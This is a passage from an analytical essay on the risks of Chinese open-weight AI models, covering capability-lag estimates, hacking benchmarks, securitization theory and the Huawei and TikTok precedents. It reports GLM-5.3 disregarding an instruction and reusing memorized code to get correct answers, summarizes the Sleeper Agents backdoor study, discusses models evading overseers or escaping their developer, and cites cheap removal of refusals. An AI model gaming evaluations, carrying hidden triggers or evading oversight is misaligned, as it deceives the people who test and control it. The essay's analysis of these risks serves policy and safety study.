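The two sides are often thinking about different catastrophes. One is misuse, in which someone deliberately uses a model to do harm, such as shutting down a power grid. This danger grows with the number of malicious people who have access, so followers matter most, especially those that publish weights. The exception is an attack that only the best model could carry out. A government that stole such a model could do great damage before any follower caught up.

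In an accident, a system does harm that nobody wanted, but people can still shut it down. The risk depends on how reliable the system is and how much people let it do, and neither depends on whether its developer is at the frontier. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to output code from memory, but the model repeatedly did so and used the code to reach correct answers. Frontier models misbehave too, and the system that broke into Hugging Face in July ran on OpenAI models. An accident with a frontier model could do more harm, but a cheap model running in thousands of offices has more chances to cause one.

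The frontier argument is most convincing for loss of control, in which the people responsible for a system can no longer stop or correct it. The first model able to evade its overseers for long will probably be one of the strongest in existence, and it may do so before release, when no customer or regulator has seen it. Toner excludes this risk from her argument because societies have long experience of adapting to dangerous tools but none of managing machines more capable than people.

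Followers still pose a risk, though. If the danger begins at a certain level of ability, a follower will reach that level some months later, perhaps with fewer precautions. By then the first lab may have found a reliable way to control such a model and shared it. But if the first lab avoided catastrophe only by luck, the follower will run the same risk again, and publishing the weights would let thousands of other people run it too.

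### How far behind the followers are

To estimate the gap, CAISI gives each model *i* an ability score θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty score δⱼ. The model's chance of solving the task is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ converts any number into a probability and equals one half when ability matches difficulty. CAISI finds the scores that best fit the results, giving equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then looks for an earlier American model with a similar ability score.

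CAISI (2026) used this method and found that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. The newer GPT-5.5 would have had a more than 90% chance of solving a task that DeepSeek's model had a 50% chance of solving.

DeepSeek's own results implied a gap of only about two months. The difference between the estimates comes largely from the choice of tests. DeepSeek's model scored 97% on one mathematics test, close to GPT-5.5's 100%. It was much further behind on CAISI's hacking challenges (32% against 71%) and on a private programming test (44% against 78%). CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, so it did not choose them to make DeepSeek look bad.

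In *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, Brand and Lambert (2026) still thought the result depended too much on three of the nine tests. CAISI had estimated the hacking score from only some of the tasks, and outsiders can't see the private programming test. CAISI's chart showed the gap widening, but they pointed to an index from the research group Epoch AI on which it has stayed at roughly three to seven months since R1. They also complained that both measurements gave the models only basic tools, without the programming software that developers train them to use. Lambert thinks the real gap is larger than Brand does.

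Hacking is the capability that matters most for misuse, and the measured gap between open-weight and frontier models is often smaller there. AISI found that this gap was six to ten months through most of 2025 and had since narrowed. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives Epoch's estimate for the newer GLM-5.3.

| Model | What the figure covers | Source | Months behind |
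|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall ability | CAISI | About 8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short hacking tasks | AISI | 5 |
| GLM-5.2 | Overall ability | CAISI | About 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | Hacking | CAISI | About 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | Hacking | AISI | 4 to 7 |
| GLM-5.3 | Hacking | Barry | 6 to 7 |

AISI's figure for GLM-5.2 is a range because it comes from two kinds of test. The model was four months behind on short tasks and nearly seven months behind on long attacks against simulated networks. AISI had fewer of the long tests and treated them as weaker evidence. It also warned that its figures could not be used to predict how soon open models would match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

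A lag in months can hide a large difference in ability. UK AISI and CAISI reported that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 by 32% to 24% on ExploitBench, the Chrome test, but never gained full control of the target, whereas the best American models did so in about half of the tasks. In a simulated attack with 32 steps, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the best American models step 28.5.

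Yet Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The testers concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. The simulation had no active defenders, but many small businesses have none either, so the existence of better attackers makes little difference to them.

### The report that GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview

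In November, the House committees wrote that an American developer had found Z.ai's newest model comparable to Mythos Preview at building exploits. They did not name the developer, which was Anthropic, the maker of Mythos Preview. Anthropic published the finding on September 29 in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) gives the underlying counts: GLM-5.3 built exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview in 56.

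Leaving out Anthropic's name deprived readers of information they needed to judge the claim. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, accuses it of copying, and favors mandatory testing that would apply to Z.ai's models. It also had better access to Mythos Preview than anyone else, so it was well placed to make the comparison.

Other sources support part of the finding. On September 17, CAISI had called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking, and Irregular said the same based on its own results. In Irregular's tests, the model refused none of 13 attack scenarios and completed three at least once. Z.ai reports that GLM-5.3 more than doubled GLM-5.2's results on exploit tests. But Barry estimates that GLM-5.3's general hacking ability is at the level of closed models from early 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The match is therefore credible for building exploits but not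 established for hacking as a whole.

Some of the success may also come from memorization. In a separate Irregular test of finding flaws in open-source software, code that GLM-5.3 had memorized in training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs the researchers examined. They had seen closed models do this too, so memorization is a reason to distrust such scores for open and closed models alike.

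The House committees concluded that Chinese models were no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity. The dates support that conclusion for exploits. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14 and held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The skill became freely available a little under five months after Anthropic's announcement. But GLM-5.3 had only caught up with April's frontier, which had since advanced. In June, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber was beating Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 on key tests.

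GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, released two months earlier, and all of its gains came from further training. Z.ai wrote that hacking ability had "developed faster than we expected." That statement does not fit well with Anthropic's allegation that Z.ai set out to copy hacking skill, although a company can aim for an ability and get more of it than it planned. Either way, a follower can acquire a dangerous skill too quickly for outsiders to anticipate it.

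The damage so far has been smaller than the strongest warnings suggested. Blanco found no serious attack publicly attributed to GLM-5.3 by October 6. The next day, CrowdStrike named it as one of the models used in the South Korean bank breaches, though not the main one. Earlier that month, Lambert had argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked in April. Lambert (2026) reconsidered this argument in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* on October 30, after a wave of newly disclosed flaws that some people called "Black October," and largely stood by it, but admitted to being nervous about it. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI #192* that same week that well-meaning security researchers had carried out most of the important hacks, and that this would eventually change.

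### The adaptation buffer

Toner calls the time between a frontier model showing an ability and that ability becoming widely available an "adaptation buffer." During that time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. She accepts that a dangerous ability will spread eventually, and wants governments to use the delay to prepare instead of trying to prevent the spread forever. Her suggestions include helping power and water companies rework their security, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and stockpiling protective equipment. Governments and developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying open releases or by predicting a new ability earlier.

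Anthropic tried to use such a buffer with its limited release of Mythos Preview. According to Fasano and colleagues, the selected defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software, but more work remains after a flaw is found.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, publishes some security fixes before users receive them. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) showed that GLM-5.3, with about $1,000 of computing, could work backward from those fixes to the flaws and build an attack. The attack worked against six recent versions of Firefox and could read a user's files when the user merely loaded a web page. A criminal would still have to get people to visit the page, as Lambert pointed out, but defenders can't count a flaw as closed until the fix reaches users.

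Suppose, to use an invented number, that defenders need ten months to prepare for a new hacking ability, and they start on the day a frontier model first shows it. The exposed period is ten months minus the followers' lag behind the frontier, or zero if the lag is longer.

- With a lag of eight months, the exposed period is 10 − 8 = 2 months.
- With a lag of five months, it is 10 − 5 = 5 months.

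The lag has shrunk by three months, or a little over a third, but the exposed period is two and a half times as long. A delay like Z.ai's would shorten the exposed period by two weeks, but defenders would lose four times that if they spent two months deciding whether to believe the warning.

This calculation works best for hacking, where defenders can finish much of the work in months. If preparing for an engineered virus took three years, an eight-month lag would leave 28 months of exposure and a five-month lag would leave 31, so the shorter lag would hardly change the danger.

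The calculation also leaves out misuse of the frontier model during the buffer by thieves, insiders or customers who get past its safeguards. It assumes that a model's abilities are fixed on release, although Toner warns that new techniques could suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking. Accidents and loss of control can also happen before an ability spreads. A frontier model could escape its developer on the first day of the eight months, when the calculation puts exposure at zero.

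### How leaders and followers affect each other

A frontier lab makes its followers' work easier by showing that a goal is reachable and worth paying for, even if none of them copies its model's answers. Fasano and colleagues write that Anthropic thought Mythos Preview's ability would eventually spread to many other models. Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai then presented GLM-5.3 as a challenge to Mythos's restricted access and argued that small security teams and open-source developers should have such tools too. A lab that builds something dangerous while expecting others to do the same is partly responsible for the consequences, though that doesn't excuse a follower that releases its own version carelessly.

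This ability might have emerged even without Mythos. Axios reported in June that researchers could already find many of the same flaws without it, and that the security company Aisle claimed its own system was doing better in several tests. If Anthropic had never built Mythos Preview, a model like GLM-5.3 might have come later, but defenders would have had no warning from an earlier model.

There is less evidence that followers make the frontier labs hurry. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that three days after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a warning about open-weight models with advanced hacking skills. The warning is evidence of concern but not of a faster release. David Sacks's demand that American models drop limits that Chinese models lack is clearer evidence of pressure, but to loosen safeguards rather than to release models sooner.

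The leading labs also face closer competition from each other. In October, Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon two weeks after its previous model, Argon, though Mowshowitz noted that nobody outside Google could use it yet. A Chinese model half a year behind seems unlikely to explain that schedule. Followers probably affect the leading labs more through prices. If customers can get last winter's capabilities for very little, they will pay for a leading model only while it is clearly better. This gives the leading labs a reason to keep advancing even if they could trust each other to slow down.

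## How Chinese models came to be treated as a national security threat

A fast follower with weak safeguards would worry safety researchers wherever it was based. But since 2025, the argument in Washington has increasingly depended on whom the developers must obey. Political scientists have a theory of how an ordinary policy problem becomes a matter of national security. The theory helps separate what officials have shown about Chinese models from what they have persuaded others to accept.

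### Securitization

In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde argued that calling something a security issue is a political act. A speaker with some authority declares a threat to the survival of something the audience values, such as the state, and asks for a measure that normal politics would not allow. This is a "securitizing move," and it securitizes the issue only if the audience accepts it.

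*From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) summarizes securitization theory as treating security as a socially constructed status, not an objective condition. For example, a minister who says that cheap foreign steel eliminates jobs is making an ordinary trade argument. If the minister says that the country cannot defend itself without its own steel, and parliament then bans imports without the usual hearings, the minister has securitized steel, whether or not the country really needs it.

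E-International Relations' *Conceptualizing Security* explains that the original theory treats securitization as a speech act, a statement that does something by being spoken, as a promise does. Thierry Balzacq, a later theorist, objected that this gives too much weight to the words, and that success depends more on the circumstances, the speaker's power and what the audience already fears. A warning about a Chinese chatbot would have had much less effect a year before R1 than in the week Nvidia's shares fell sharply. *The Audience in Securitization Theory* describes the audience as the part of the theory that most needs development. With a congressional report, for example, it is hard to say whether the audience is voters, other legislators or the companies that use Chinese models.

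Rita Floyd, another political scientist, asks when securitization is morally justified. In E-International Relations' *Interview*, she distinguishes rhetorical securitization, in which the audience only accepts the claim, from full securitization, in which the speaker or someone under the speaker's power also changes behavior. Her main conditions for justified securitization are that the threat is real and existential, that what it threatens deserves protection, and that the speaker sincerely means to protect it. The measures must also do less harm than they prevent and have a better chance of working than milder ones. In *Beyond Floyd's Just Securitization Theory*, Rataj (2022) objects that Floyd underestimates how hard it is to tell whether a threat is real.

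### Four official warnings

| Warning | Said to be under threat | Main audience | Measures sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| House Select Committee's DeepSeek report, April 2025 | Americans' data and the US lead in technology | Congress and the administration | Tighter chip controls, no federal use of Chinese models |
| House Homeland Security subcommittee hearing, March 2026 | Domestic security and the US technology base | Both parties in Congress | From the senior Democrat: more research funding, a stronger cybersecurity agency |
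| Advisory by three security agencies, September 2026 | US technological leadership | American AI companies | Detecting distillers, altering answers to them, sharing intelligence |
| Joint House report, November 2026 | Networks, critical infrastructure and economic independence | Congress and American businesses | Twelve recommendations, including limits on federal and infrastructure use |

The committee's Republican chairman and its senior Democrat both supported the DeepSeek report. It called the company "a profound threat to our nation's security," but some of the language around the report went further than its evidence. PYMNTS's *House Select Committee Says DeepSeek Is Threat to US Security* quotes a statement at the launch that DeepSeek "isn't just another AI app — it's a weapon." The announcement, House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report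 on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), claimed that DeepSeek "covertly funnels American user data to the Chinese Communist Party," although DeepSeek's privacy policy, which the committee cited, disclosed that it stored data in China. The committee also wrote that DeepSeek's login page contained links to China Mobile, a state-owned telecommunications company, but acknowledged that nobody had confirmed how much data went there. It had good evidence that data went to China, but it presented no record of the Party receiving any.

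By March 2026, the opposition was arguing mainly about the remedy. Bennie Thompson, the Homeland Security Committee's senior Democrat, accepted that Chinese entities were stealing American AI (*Subcommittee Hearing Statement of Ranking Member Bennie G. Thompson*, 2026). He blamed the Trump administration for driving out a third of the staff of CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, and for allowing sales of advanced chips to China. When a political opponent accepts the threat and complains that the government is doing too little about it, that is good evidence that rhetorical securitization has succeeded. It is weaker evidence that officials manufactured the threat, because both parties could have found the same facts convincing.

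The September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), used more technical language. Technological leadership is an important national interest, but losing some of it would not threaten the country's survival, so the advisory is a weak example of securitization in the 1998 sense. Most of its measures are also routine. The exception is its advice that companies "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers. A wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers without knowing it, which is the kind of hidden behavior officials fear in Chinese models.

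The advisory also weakens its credibility by listing GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Those two models came out in August and September 2025, after that period ended and more than half a year after R1. DeepSeek might have used them for later updates, but not for the original R1. The agencies also stated that Moonshot took significant amounts of data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. This supports the White House's accusation, but the agencies' summary includes no data that outsiders could use to check the claim.

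### The November findings

Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) gives the joint House report's title as "Beijing's AI Playbook." Its five findings, shortened, are:

1. American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely, and much of that use is hard to track.
2. Price, customization and near-frontier performance drive adoption, and the United States has no open-weight alternative that competes on both price and performance.
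3. Much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities taken from American models, and American firms help supply training data.
4. Publishing weights is a deliberate Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent.
5. The risks are growing, and the models may behave in ways that ordinary tests miss.

According to Bot Mutiny, the committees found that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from the leading site for open models over the previous year. The committees also cited reporting by Forbes that Chinese labs pay American data-labeling firms roughly $500 million a year for training data. These open purchases complicate the story of theft.

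The fifth finding comes closest to showing that a model is dangerous to the company running it, but some of its evidence applies to open-weight models in general. The committees reported that someone could cut the refusal rate of Zhipu's newest model from about 95% to between 3% and 6% for an estimated $4,400. That is a serious weakness, but American open-weight models probably have it too.

The chairmen described the companies' use of Chinese models more mildly in July 2026 than in April. In April, they said that building products on "Chinese Communist AI models" threatened critical infrastructure (House Select Committee on China, *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere*, 2026). In July, they recognized that companies may choose these models because they are capable, cheaper and easier to customize (House Select Committee on China, *House Committees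 Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI*, 2026). The July description fits the cases better. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen to handle about 80,000 customer support exchanges a day, according to Bot Mutiny, and customer support for holiday rentals is not critical infrastructure in any ordinary sense. Anysphere's use worries people more because its Cursor tool writes software for other companies, and because customers didn't know its flagship model was built on one from Moonshot until an outside developer identified it.

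### Whether the developers answer to Beijing

The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee wrote that Chinese developers increasingly "answer to Beijing." This could mean that the government can give the companies orders, that it supports them, or that it already directs what they build. The evidence is strongest that the government can give orders and weakest that it already directs what the companies build.

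China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations and citizens to support and cooperate with the state's intelligence work. The Data Security Law of 2021 requires them to cooperate when police or state security bodies collect data for national security or criminal investigations. Both laws require officials to follow legal procedures, but China has no independent court where a company could realistically defeat a demand from the security services. American law also lets the government compel companies to hand over foreigners' communications, but an American company can contest such an order before a judge, and some have. Beijing could therefore compel a Chinese AI company to hand over data, but the laws are not evidence of how often it has done so. It is also unclear from the laws whether the state could order a company to sabotage its own product.

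There is also evidence of state support. The House committees quote a Chinese State Council instruction to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence," and researchers at a state academy who wrote about "high-stickiness ecosystem binding." The committees also describe state investment funds and subsidized computing. But Meinhardt and colleagues found that a wide range of actors drives China's open-weight development, with different commercial strategies that may not succeed. State support therefore doesn't show that the government designed the industry. The three American security agencies wrote only that distillation happened "likely with Chinese government awareness." In written testimony for a Select Committee hearing in April 2026, Mahmood went further, calling it an "illicit, state-backed campaign," though he accepted that Chinese companies had sometimes competed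 legitimately.

The House Select Committee on China's report on DeepSeek contains mixed evidence on whether the state directs the company. The committee found that the founder, Liang Wenfeng, kept effective control and that his hedge fund had supplied $420 million, which suggests a private firm. As evidence of state ties, it cited DeepSeek's location in a subsidized technology district and the military research of Liang's former teacher, but neither shows that the state runs the company. A later letter from the committee cites research on the use of DeepSeek in China's military and public security systems. Such use matters for export controls, but anyone can download DeepSeek's weights, so an army's use of them does not prove that the company works for the army.

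The committees may have better evidence. Their November report has an annex on Zhipu and the Chinese military's Cyberspace Force, and a second annex that is classified. Legislators who have read the classified annex may reasonably be more worried than outsiders, but a business deciding whether to use Qwen cannot take it into account.

### Servers in China and weights at home

The argument about data is strong for DeepSeek's own app. The Select Committee also reported, citing outside security researchers, that the app sent much of its data without proper encryption, which would be careless in an app from any country and could let others besides the Chinese government intercept the data.

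The data-security argument is much weaker for downloaded weights. Airbnb runs Qwen on servers in the United States, and neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had a commercial agreement with a Chinese developer, according to Bot Mutiny. Running the weights on domestic servers reduces the risk but does not remove it, because a model can still send data out if a firm lets it browse the web as an agent.

The federal order against DeepSeek treats the two arrangements together. *DeepSeek fires back at U.S. federal agency ban* (Chan, 2026) reported that the notice cited DeepSeek's servers in China and the possibility that Chinese authorities could access sensitive American data. But the order also covers other companies' products developed using DeepSeek, which may send no data to China. The government would need a different reason to include those products, such as a fear of hidden faults in the weights.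 The order was in force for almost three months before the government made it public, which comes closer to an exceptional measure than anything in the House reports.

### Censorship and hidden behavior

Political censorship is the best-documented charge. The Select Committee wrote that DeepSeek altered or suppressed answers on politically sensitive topics in 85% of cases. The figure came from the software company Promptfoo, which had collected questions on subjects that Beijing restricts, so it doesn't apply to the model's answers in general. Taiwan News changed the figure to more than 85% of content related to Taiwan when it reported the finding.

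The committee described two ways that DeepSeek censors answers. Its service filters some answers after the model has begun to write them, and training makes the model itself avoid or slant certain subjects. Downloading the weights removes only the filter, but more training can reduce the censorship in the model. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity published a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on censored subjects. Censorship is a good reason not to use an unaltered Chinese model to teach history or summarize the news, but it does not much affect a tool that answers hotel guests' questions about late check-in.

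The Select Committee wrote that because outsiders could not see how far the state controlled DeepSeek, the model's answers "must be assumed to serve Beijing's strategic interests." This claim went far beyond what the committee had observed. Such caution may be sensible in a defense ministry, but it replaces evidence with an assumption that the company cannot disprove.

Seven months later, CrowdStrike produced the most important evidence of hidden behavior. It asked DeepSeek-R1 to write programs and found severe security flaws in 19% of them when the prompts contained nothing political, and in about 27% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike tested the downloaded weights, so running the model on one's own computer would not prevent the problem. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, covered the study in *DeepSeek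 May Intentionally Produce Malicious Code Due to Chinese Political Bias* (2025). The word "intentionally" goes beyond the result, because CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to write bad code. It suggested that the flaws were a side effect of training the model to follow the Chinese Communist Party's line.

An accidental flaw can still harm people, in this case mostly Tibetans, Uyghurs and others whom Beijing already represses. It also supports the House committees' fifth finding, since a tester who never mentions Tibet would not notice it. But a backdoor is a fault that somebody plants deliberately and can later trigger, so an accidental flaw isn't one. CAISI found no backdoor in the DeepSeek models it tested.

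A planted trigger can be very hard to detect, so failing to find one doesn't prove that a model has none. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behavior. Any lab, Chinese or not, could do the same, and a buyer checking the model's ordinary work would see nothing wrong. There is no public evidence that a Chinese developer has done this.

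### Two studies of how officials talk

Guo and Zhang compared official policy texts on AI from the United States, the European Union and China for 2023 to 2025. Their software moved a window of 15 words through each text and recorded which terms appeared together. To measure how closely two terms x and y were associated, they used

NPMI = ln[p(x,y) / (p(x)p(y))] ÷ −ln p(x,y),

where p(x,y) is the share of windows containing both terms. The result is 0 if the terms meet only as often as chance would predict and 1 if they always appear together.

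"Safety" was closest to "health" in the European texts (0.517) and to "robustness" in the American ones (0.383). In the Chinese texts, the word closest to *anquan*, which means both safety and security, was "stability" (0.242). Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments use the same words to mean different things. If they are right, the Chinese government would consider a model safer if it avoided talking about Tiananmen Square, while the US government would treat that avoidance as evidence of a threat.

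The American result is fragile, however. Because the window moves one word at a time, each use of a word appears in 15 windows. "Robustness" appears in only 15, so it seems to have been used just once. The American texts also include President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump revoked when he returned to office in January 2025. Guo and Zhang acknowledge that policy texts may not match what governments do. Their study covers AI policy in general, so it can't show whether officials exaggerated the danger of Chinese models.

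*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analyzes about 15 hours of testimony from six Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024. It identifies three themes that industry witnesses put forward and senators took up: that AI would bring enormous benefits, that nobody could stop it, and that American companies were building it in line with American values. Leach calls the third theme "AI nationalism." In one hearing, Senator Chris Coons worried that China was insisting on AI that reinforced the Communist Party's values.

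The hearings are useful for Balzacq's point about context because they took place before R1. Some senators already thought of AI as a contest between national systems, so the warnings about DeepSeek reached a receptive audience. But Leach selected representative quotations without counting how often each theme appeared, and she was studying the industry's influence on regulation, not securitization. Her paper gives the number of witnesses as 21 in one place and 16 in another. It also can't show that companies caused the senators' views, which may have come from China's actual policies.

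### Telling an accurate warning from a securitizing move

An official who warns of a real danger can also be securitizing it, and Floyd would approve if the danger is grave enough and the response is proportionate. According to Rataj, Floyd judges a threat from another actor by examining that actor's intentions and capabilities and comparing its words with its deeds. For Chinese AI, the capability to interfere is fairly clear, but the intention mostly isn't.

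It is more useful to ask whether officials would have said something different had the facts been different, because otherwise their warnings tell the public nothing. An official following the evidence would drop the complaint about data flowing to China, or give a different reason for concern, when a company runs the weights on a sealed American server. The November foreword partly does this, since it focuses more on dependence and model behavior than on data. The federal order does not, judging by the reasons reported so far.

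Researchers could check the warning about hidden behavior by repeating CrowdStrike's test on many Chinese and Western models, using subjects that are sensitive in each developer's country. The warning would gain a lot of support if only the Chinese models wrote worse code, and finding a planted trigger in published weights would almost prove it. If years of searching found neither, officials should become less confident in the warning. If they instead treated every failed search as proof of better concealment, no evidence could count against their claim.

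### Beijing's reply and the American answer

On October 20, 2026, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that China opposes "the overstretching of the concept of national security," Chan reported. DeepSeek did not immediately respond. That complaint applies fairly well to the press releases about weapons and Communist models. But in the reported remarks, Mao did not deny that Chinese authorities could obtain data from DeepSeek's servers, which was one of the stated reasons for the order. China also defines security broadly at home, using the same word for software flaws and threats to social order.

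The best American answer is that relying on Chinese AI is risky even without a backdoor or bad intentions. In June, CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argued that wide adoption of Chinese AI gives the Communist Party leverage "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger." On this view, waiting for proof of abuse would be foolish, because by then the models would be in thousands of products. The House chairmen point to Huawei. Removing its equipment and that of ZTE, another Chinese company, took a $5 billion program. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies told Smalley that companies will always ignore security "in pursuit of a lower front end cost." He has a point, since a firm that saves money with a cheap model does not bear the consequences of the national dependence it adds to.

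Open weights are a poor tool for this kind of leverage, though, because a developer can't take them back. If Alibaba stopped supplying Airbnb, Airbnb would still have its copy of Qwen. DoorDash told the House committees that replacing one Chinese model built into a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could move most other uses almost immediately. China's leverage would come mainly from later versions, which a developer could sell at a higher price or keep within China. The committees note that some new licenses already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms.

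## Huawei and TikTok as precedents

Americans who argue about Chinese AI models often compare them to Huawei's mobile network equipment and the video app TikTok. The House chairmen cite Huawei as evidence that Washington acts too slowly, while critics of restrictions cite TikTok as evidence that it acts on suspicion. Both comparisons fit a Chinese company's online AI service much better than they fit downloaded weights.

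### Huawei, from the first warning to the removal program

In 2012, after an 11-month investigation, the House Intelligence Committee advised American companies not to use equipment from Huawei or ZTE. Pinsent Masons' *Chinese telecoms firms pose national security risk, US intelligence committee claims* quotes Huawei's reply that the committee had "failed to provide clear information or evidence" for its concerns. Carriers, mostly small and rural, kept buying the equipment because it was cheap and worked, according to the House Homeland Security Committee.

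The US government became much more aggressive from 2018. In May 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List, which cut it off from many American chips and much American software. The United States also pressed its allies to keep Huawei out of their 5G networks. *Who's Afraid of Huawei?* (Taylor, 2019) described "alarmist rhetoric" and threats to limit trade and intelligence sharing with close allies that used the company's equipment.

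Congress then passed a law to pay smaller carriers for removing Huawei and ZTE equipment. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which runs the program, approved cost estimates of $4.98 billion but initially had only $1.9 billion to spend. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury after Spectrum Auction Pays Off Rip-and-Replace* (2026) reports that carriers were therefore promised only about 39.5% of their approved costs. Congress let the FCC borrow the missing $3.08 billion in December 2024, and the agency repaid the loan in 2026 with proceeds from an auction of radio frequencies.

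Most carriers had until May 8, 2026 to finish removing the equipment. In June, fourteen years after the committee's warning, the FCC told Congress in *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026) that carriers had certified complete removal for 53 of 126 projects. Most of the others had received extensions.

### What British inspectors found

The best public evidence about Huawei's equipment came from Britain, which chose to inspect it. In 2010 Huawei and the British government set up an evaluation center in Oxfordshire. Huawei owned it, but its staff needed the same security clearance as British intelligence officers. A board led by the head of the government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) supervised the work.

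The board published its harshest findings in *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019). The center evaluated 39 products in 2018 and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to British phone companies. Many were elementary, such as default passwords and memory errors in software that outsiders could reach over the network. Some serious flaws from earlier versions remained in newer ones. The law firm Skadden (2019) called the report the most detailed public account of Huawei's security flaws that any national government had given.

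The inspectors could read Huawei's source code, the text that programmers write, but phone networks run a compiled version that a computer builds from it. Huawei's build process was so disorderly that the center could not confirm that the two matched. The board said it could give only "limited assurance" that Britain could manage the long-term risk.

The NCSC blamed the defects on basic engineering failures that "a range of actors" could exploit. It did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects. Huawei's chairman at the time, Guo Ping, said the board's report attested that the company's equipment had no backdoors (Huawei, 2019). The board had not established that, and could hardly have done so while its inspectors could not match the code they read to the code in use.

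A year later, the inspectors reported a flaw "of national significance," which Huawei had fixed before anyone exploited it, according to ITPro's *Huawei kit contained flaws of 'national significance', NCSC reports*. They again found no sign of state interference.

The American accusation was more serious and much harder to check. Kartasasmita and Kurnadi cite a February 2020 news report that the US government had found Huawei had backdoor access to mobile networks around the world, in *The Securitization of Chinese Technology Companies in the United States of America*. The government did not publish evidence that outside engineers could use to confirm this. It also has not publicly shown that Huawei used its equipment to spy on American carriers' customers for Beijing.

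Inspection couldn't settle whether Beijing might one day order Huawei to help it. IT World Canada noted that the British board did not address that question. *Huawei and National Security*, from the Washington think tank R Street Institute, argues that nobody can verify a Chinese company's independence while the Communist Party's power has no legitimate checks. But the institute also thought bans were unlikely to reduce the security risk in the long run.

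### TikTok and the evidence the Supreme Court accepted

In August 2020 President Trump issued an executive order prohibiting transactions with TikTok's Chinese parent, ByteDance, under emergency economic powers, but courts blocked the prohibitions because they exceeded those powers. In a second order, he required ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business. The Biden administration spent 2021 and 2022 negotiating a security agreement with ByteDance instead, but officials decided that the company's proposal did not reduce the risk enough.

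Congress passed a law in April 2024, by 360 votes to 58 in the House and 79 to 18 in the Senate. It prohibited American companies from distributing, maintaining or updating TikTok from January 19, 2025 unless ByteDance sold it. The sale also had to end any cooperation with ByteDance on the algorithm that picks videos for users.

TikTok and some of its users argued that the law violated their freedom of speech. The US Supreme Court upheld it without dissent in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), two days before the deadline. The justices did not require proof that China had ever taken Americans' data from TikTok. They relied on these points:

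- TikTok had 170 million American users and collected detailed information about them, including the phone contacts of users who allowed it.
- Chinese law lets the government require companies like ByteDance to hand over data.
- The record showed that China had spent years collecting large sets of data on Americans for intelligence work.
- ByteDance had refused to agree to stop sending American data to China, where it trained the algorithm, according to the US government.

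TikTok replied that China was unlikely to use the app this way because China had better sources of information. The Court said it owed "substantial deference" to Congress's predictions, and that Congress could reasonably infer that China might use ByteDance to get the data even if it had not yet done so. The Court applied this standard to decide whether the law was constitutional, so the ruling doesn't establish that the danger was as large as TikTok's opponents claimed.

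The government also argued that China could secretly manipulate what Americans saw. The Court did not rely on this argument because it concluded that Congress would have passed the law over data collection alone. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, welcomed that decision, writing that one person's "covert content manipulation" is another's "editorial discretion." The Court also did not rely on the government's classified evidence, which TikTok's lawyers had not been allowed to see.

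TikTok also objected that Congress had left alone other apps that could collect just as much data. The Court answered that a government need not address every part of a problem at once. But it called its holding narrow and said a law aimed at any other speaker would need a separate inquiry.

### The sale that followed

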